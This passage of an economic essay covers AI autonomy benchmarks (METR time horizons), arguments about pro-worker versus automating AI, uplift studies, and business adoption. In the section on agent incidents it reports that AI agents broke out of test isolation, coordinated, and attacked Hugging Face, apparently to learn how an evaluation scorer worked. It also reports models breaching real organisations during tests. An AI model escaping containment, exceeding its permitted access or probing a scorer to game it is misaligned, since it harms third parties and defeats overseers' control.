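Government also spends far more on work than on software. Acemoglu and colleagues note that US public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, nearly three times the four companies' planned capital spending. Public money also covers 92% of spending on schools. Mammography software spread rapidly after Medicare raised its payment, which suggests that payment rules can change a market.

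### Why autonomy scores sell

METR expresses the best-known autonomy score in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

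| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for GPT-5 is probably a little high. Recent estimates suggest that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

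An employer can multiply these hours by a wage. At $150 an hour, a 16-hour task is worth $2,400 of labour, but the model saves less than that because it fails half the time and somebody has to check its work. If checking takes four hours and a person must redo every failed task from scratch, the average cost is $600 + 0.5 × $2,400 = $1,800, before paying for the model. The saving is at most $600. That maximum would double to $1,200 if checking took no time, but the time horizon doesn't measure how long checking takes.

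A buyer who wants a success rate above 50% must accept shorter tasks. If β is 0.8, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than three hours.

METR's measurement has reached its limit. In May 2026 METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by early October it did not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring longer horizons requires timing people on longer tasks. Fifty tasks of 40 hours each, with three experts per task at $150 an hour, would cost $900,000, more than the trial that ranks Systems A and B. Esposito and Zhang expect such costs to rise faster and faster as models improve, because few experts can write problems that the best models still fail. Autonomy benchmarks are therefore losing some of their cost advantage, but they keep the rest because testers can reuse the same tasks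 on every new model until the models solve them or the answers leak.

Autonomy tests are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A program that checks bug fixes can score millions of attempts, while a trial with 400 people per group yields one result after several months. Kulveit and colleagues would like developers to train on signals from records of human-AI work, but accept that somebody must first show that these signals measure good collaboration. They also cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which making a system as accurate as possible on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found the system hard to predict.

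Slow results that can't be used in training are a better explanation than price alone for why developers neglect uplift studies. The comparison of five products would cost $3.3 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in less than half an hour.

Some developers also say they want autonomy. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Research acceleration* (2026), it repeated its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said it already had an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI would be the first to use its automated researcher, and faster research is likely to matter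 more to it than any government contract.

### The argument that markets undersupply assistance

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. An "Automator" guides untrained people through a repair. An "Assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. A third tool, "Liftoff", prepares them to work on spacecraft. Airlines might profit from any of these, but the Automator would lower mechanics' pay, because airlines would no longer need their training.

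They sort technologies into five categories and consider only one, technology that creates new tasks requiring new expertise, unambiguously good for workers. Tools that make workers faster at their present tasks can raise or lower wages, depending on how far prices fall. Tools that let less trained people do skilled work can also raise or lower wages, as can better machines. Automation makes existing expertise less valuable.

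Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not buy AI assistance even when it is useful. The most interesting is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, because their employer depends on them. Suppose a mechanic earns $100,000 but could earn only $70,000 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $85,000 a year. The employer saves $15,000 by buying the machine, but the economy loses $15,000, because it spends $85,000 to free labour worth $70,000 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues think the US tax code adds to this bias towards automation, because it taxes hiring much more heavily than software.

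Developers that have learned to sell automation tend to keep selling it, and start-ups build what the large companies will buy. Acemoglu also blames the pursuit of AGI, which he called "the enemy of pro-worker AI" at an event MIT Sloan describes.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured the shortfall in AI assistance. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes about where investment is going. They are more cautious in the abstract of their working paper than in the policy version, writing only that market failures "may lead to" underinvestment.

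Their argument also depends on how good AI becomes. They expect collaboration to beat automation in most expert work because an automated system must be nearly flawless, while a tool like a stethoscope is useful even though it can't diagnose anyone. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that very large productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI, which he and his co-authors consider distant. They wrote in February 2026, before the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to more than 60% in six months. That rise makes a policy that depends on AI staying unreliable look riskier, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

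Their nine policy directions include the grants and prizes discussed earlier and more AI expertise in government. They would also steer AI in health care and education, tax labour and software more equally, enforce antitrust law, give workers a say, protect experts whose work trains their replacements, and loosen licensing so that a nurse with AI can do some of a doctor's work. None of these requires an assistive metric, though a government that paid for AI to help nurses would want to know whether it was helping them.

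### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans was "very much annoyed" by the paper. He argues on his Substack that the paper's definition contains a paradox, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people a skill expands what workers can do but also makes the skill less scarce. Schools did both when they taught everyone to read, and few people think universal education was bad for workers.

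Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that an AI aid for teachers would lead schools to hire more teachers, but it might instead let less trained people teach. Gans thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as it failed to price pollution, and he sees no obvious link between the paper's policies and any such failure.

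*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses Gans's criticism to argue against steering AI at all. It adds that planners lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis.

Such examples show that forecasts of lost jobs can be wrong. But the institute also predicts that AI will eventually lead to higher wages, which is a forecast about the same unpredictable process. Its own railway example includes canal workers who lost their jobs.

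Gans goes too far on market failure. The mechanic's wage and unequal taxes are both specific cases in which an employer profits from a wasteful machine. He is right, though, that several of the nine policies would correct neither.

His doubts about prediction are more serious for assistive metrics. An official can measure uplift without forecasting anything, but a high uplift doesn't make a tool good for workers. Here are some invented scores for the aircraft tools.

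| | Alone | With the Automator | With the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers | 20 | 80 | 35 |
| Certified mechanics | 75 | 83 | 88 |

In a trial with untrained workers, the Automator would show an uplift of 60 and the Assistant 15. With certified mechanics, the Automator would show 8 and the Assistant 13. The ranking depends on who takes part, so an agency that recruited untrained workers because they cost less would reward the tool that makes mechanics' training worthless. The agency has to decide whom it wants to help before running a trial.

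An uplift study would miss new tasks, because nobody has a baseline score on work that doesn't exist yet. New tasks are the one category that Acemoglu and colleagues consider clearly good for workers.

Employers can also use the same technology in opposite ways. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that coaches custodial workers with Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers. They guess that the two rely on much the same technology and differ in whether the employer wants to support workers or control them. They can't predict which use will prevail. A government buyer has an advantage because it is usually also the employer, and can decide how its staff will use what it buys.

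### When one worker's uplift costs another a job

Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 20 claims a day, and an AI assistant raises that to 25. Eight people can now do the work of ten. All ten keep their jobs only if the office has 25% more claims to decide, or uses the time saved to decide claims more carefully. Even a perfectly designed assistant can therefore have the same effect on employment as software that automates two jobs.

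For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), only two had eliminated a role and laid somebody off because of automation. But two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. The sample was not random and included only Anthropic customers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

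The people who lose from uplift in this study are mostly contractors and applicants, who would not appear in a trial of current staff. An institution that wants to protect employment has to count jobs and measure uplift.

### What companies buy

Some private demand for assistance already exists. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies a conversation with Claude as augmentation when the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with the model. In January 2026, it put augmentation at 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, the figure quoted earlier. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, automation still dominated.

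The June edition, the latest as of mid-November, gives no new overall figure. But Anthropic (2026) found that people delegated more in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat and office products. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in those products but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The index counts conversations, so an hour of an agent's work can count the same as a quick question. Augmentation could therefore still make up more than half of conversations even if agents did most of the work.

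The automation label also doesn't reliably show who is in charge. Anthropic classifies an exchange as automation when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone, even though the user is directing the work.

Users want AI both to collaborate with them and to do work for them. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users, over half hoped for an economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts. Those who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more.

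Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has a commercial reason to measure how well people and AI work together, since its business depends on clients hiring people. It built its benchmark, *UpBench*, without any push from public institutions. The benchmark consists of 322 fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers break each job into 5 to 20 criteria and judge whether AI agents' work meets them, both with and without human help, which shows how much the help improves the work. *UpBench* doesn't score freelancers working without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps them. The jobs are also simple and well defined, which probably favours the agents.

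Returns from autonomous agents have been mixed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In work that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

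The businesses in Anthropic's interviews often had trouble when managers ordered automation. Qubit reports that experts were reluctant to help build their own replacements, and that newer models soon overtook much of the AI software companies had bought. Companies did best when they reorganised work around AI and gave employees broader responsibilities. But employers have less reason to pay for assistance if workers keep the benefit. One manager complained that AI saved staff ten hours a week and they spent the time walking their dogs.

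Reorganised jobs may not last either. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of the approach as moving people's jobs toward tasks "that AI can’t yet accomplish", and those tasks change every few months.

Anthropic's experience suggests a better commercial reason to measure assistance. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. People's attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

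A company in this position should care about the result per minute of human time, which the centaur production function includes and autonomy benchmarks leave out. A developer can improve this ratio by making an agent's work easier to check, but also by removing the check, so this commercial demand won't necessarily keep people involved.

### After the agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

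As a result, OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so OpenAI evidently valued control more than it had before.

But control is different from assistance. OpenAI wanted an agent that stays within its limits, which a tester can measure without involving a user. In September, after the attack, OpenAI was still aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. None of these responses committed a developer to measuring how much its systems help people.

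Buyers don't seem to have turned away from OpenAI. Reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, though the second figure comes from unnamed sources. But US banks are tightening their controls on AI agents and planning for a possible loss of access to them, according to a headline on HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. These banks may want staff who can still do the work themselves, which is a form of demand for assistance, but a headline is thin evidence of a trend.

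### When the system does better alone

Even so, a buyer who uses System B alone can score 85 and save staff time, while the best team scores 82. There are five common reasons to choose the team anyway.

Accountability is a good reason to keep a person involved when the law requires a person to decide, or when someone affected by a decision needs a person who can explain and change it. But it doesn't always require a person to handle every case. A manager can answer for a system that makes thousands of decisions, as managers already do for staff whose work they only sample. And if employees have no time to read what their agents produce, signing it adds little accountability.

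Keeping people's skills matters most when the system might fail. Suppose staff who keep practising score 60 without AI, and staff who have stopped score 45. If the system is unavailable for a share q of the time, the team with System A is better when

82(1 − q) + 60q > 85(1 − q) + 45q

which requires q to be more than one-sixth. Few agencies would keep a system that failed one day in six. The argument is stronger for a hospital, where one bad day can be catastrophic, though regular practice without AI might protect skills more cheaply.

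Training new workers is another reason to keep people involved. HeadTopics describes a law firm whose junior lawyers learned less once AI wrote first drafts, so the firm had them correct the drafts alongside senior colleagues. Firms may provide too little of this training, since a trained lawyer can leave for a competitor. Such undertraining is a market failure of the kind Gans asks for, whereas a general preference for human work is not. Testing what workers can do without AI could help detect it.

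Error detection justifies the team only if the errors people catch matter more than the 3 points lost by including them. Suppose one case in 10,000 does 100,000 points of damage, or 10 points per case on average. Including a person is then worthwhile if they prevent more than 30% of these disasters. People may well prevent that many when the problem is a strange decision about a single claim. They are much less likely to notice hundreds of agents coordinating in the background, and limits on what agents can access would probably work better against that.

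A government may reasonably want workers to receive a larger share of income. That may be the strongest political motive for supporting assistive metrics, but it is the weakest reason for choosing a particular product. Uplift doesn't measure wages, and the companies using Claude are hiring less even where they keep their existing staff. An agency that picked System A to protect jobs would accept worse decisions on every claim to help its own caseworkers. Taxing labour less would help far more people and let the agency use the better system.
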